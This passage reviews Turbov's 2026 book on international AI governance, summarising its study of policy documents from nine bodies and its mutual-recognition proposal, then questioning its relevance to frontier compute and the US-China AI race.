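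In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that it is a mistake to focus on two powers. His group at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, ASEAN and NATO, and found that the bodies were converging on priorities such as accountability, data protection and security cooperation. Because the bodies reached these priorities separately, he expects the convergence to outlast disputes between governments. He proposes that states recognise each other's rules as equivalent when they achieve the same purpose by different means.

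This is a practical way to build common testing standards without a sweeping political agreement. But the documents show what governments say they want, which is much easier to agree on than what they will give up. Most of the shared priorities concern how people use AI, and few members of these bodies have frontier compute to restrain. A network of this kind could govern hospital software well without affecting the AI race between the United States and China.

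Trade negotiators run the US-China dialogue, so a dispute over tariffs or minerals could shut down the incident channel when tension makes it most useful. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.
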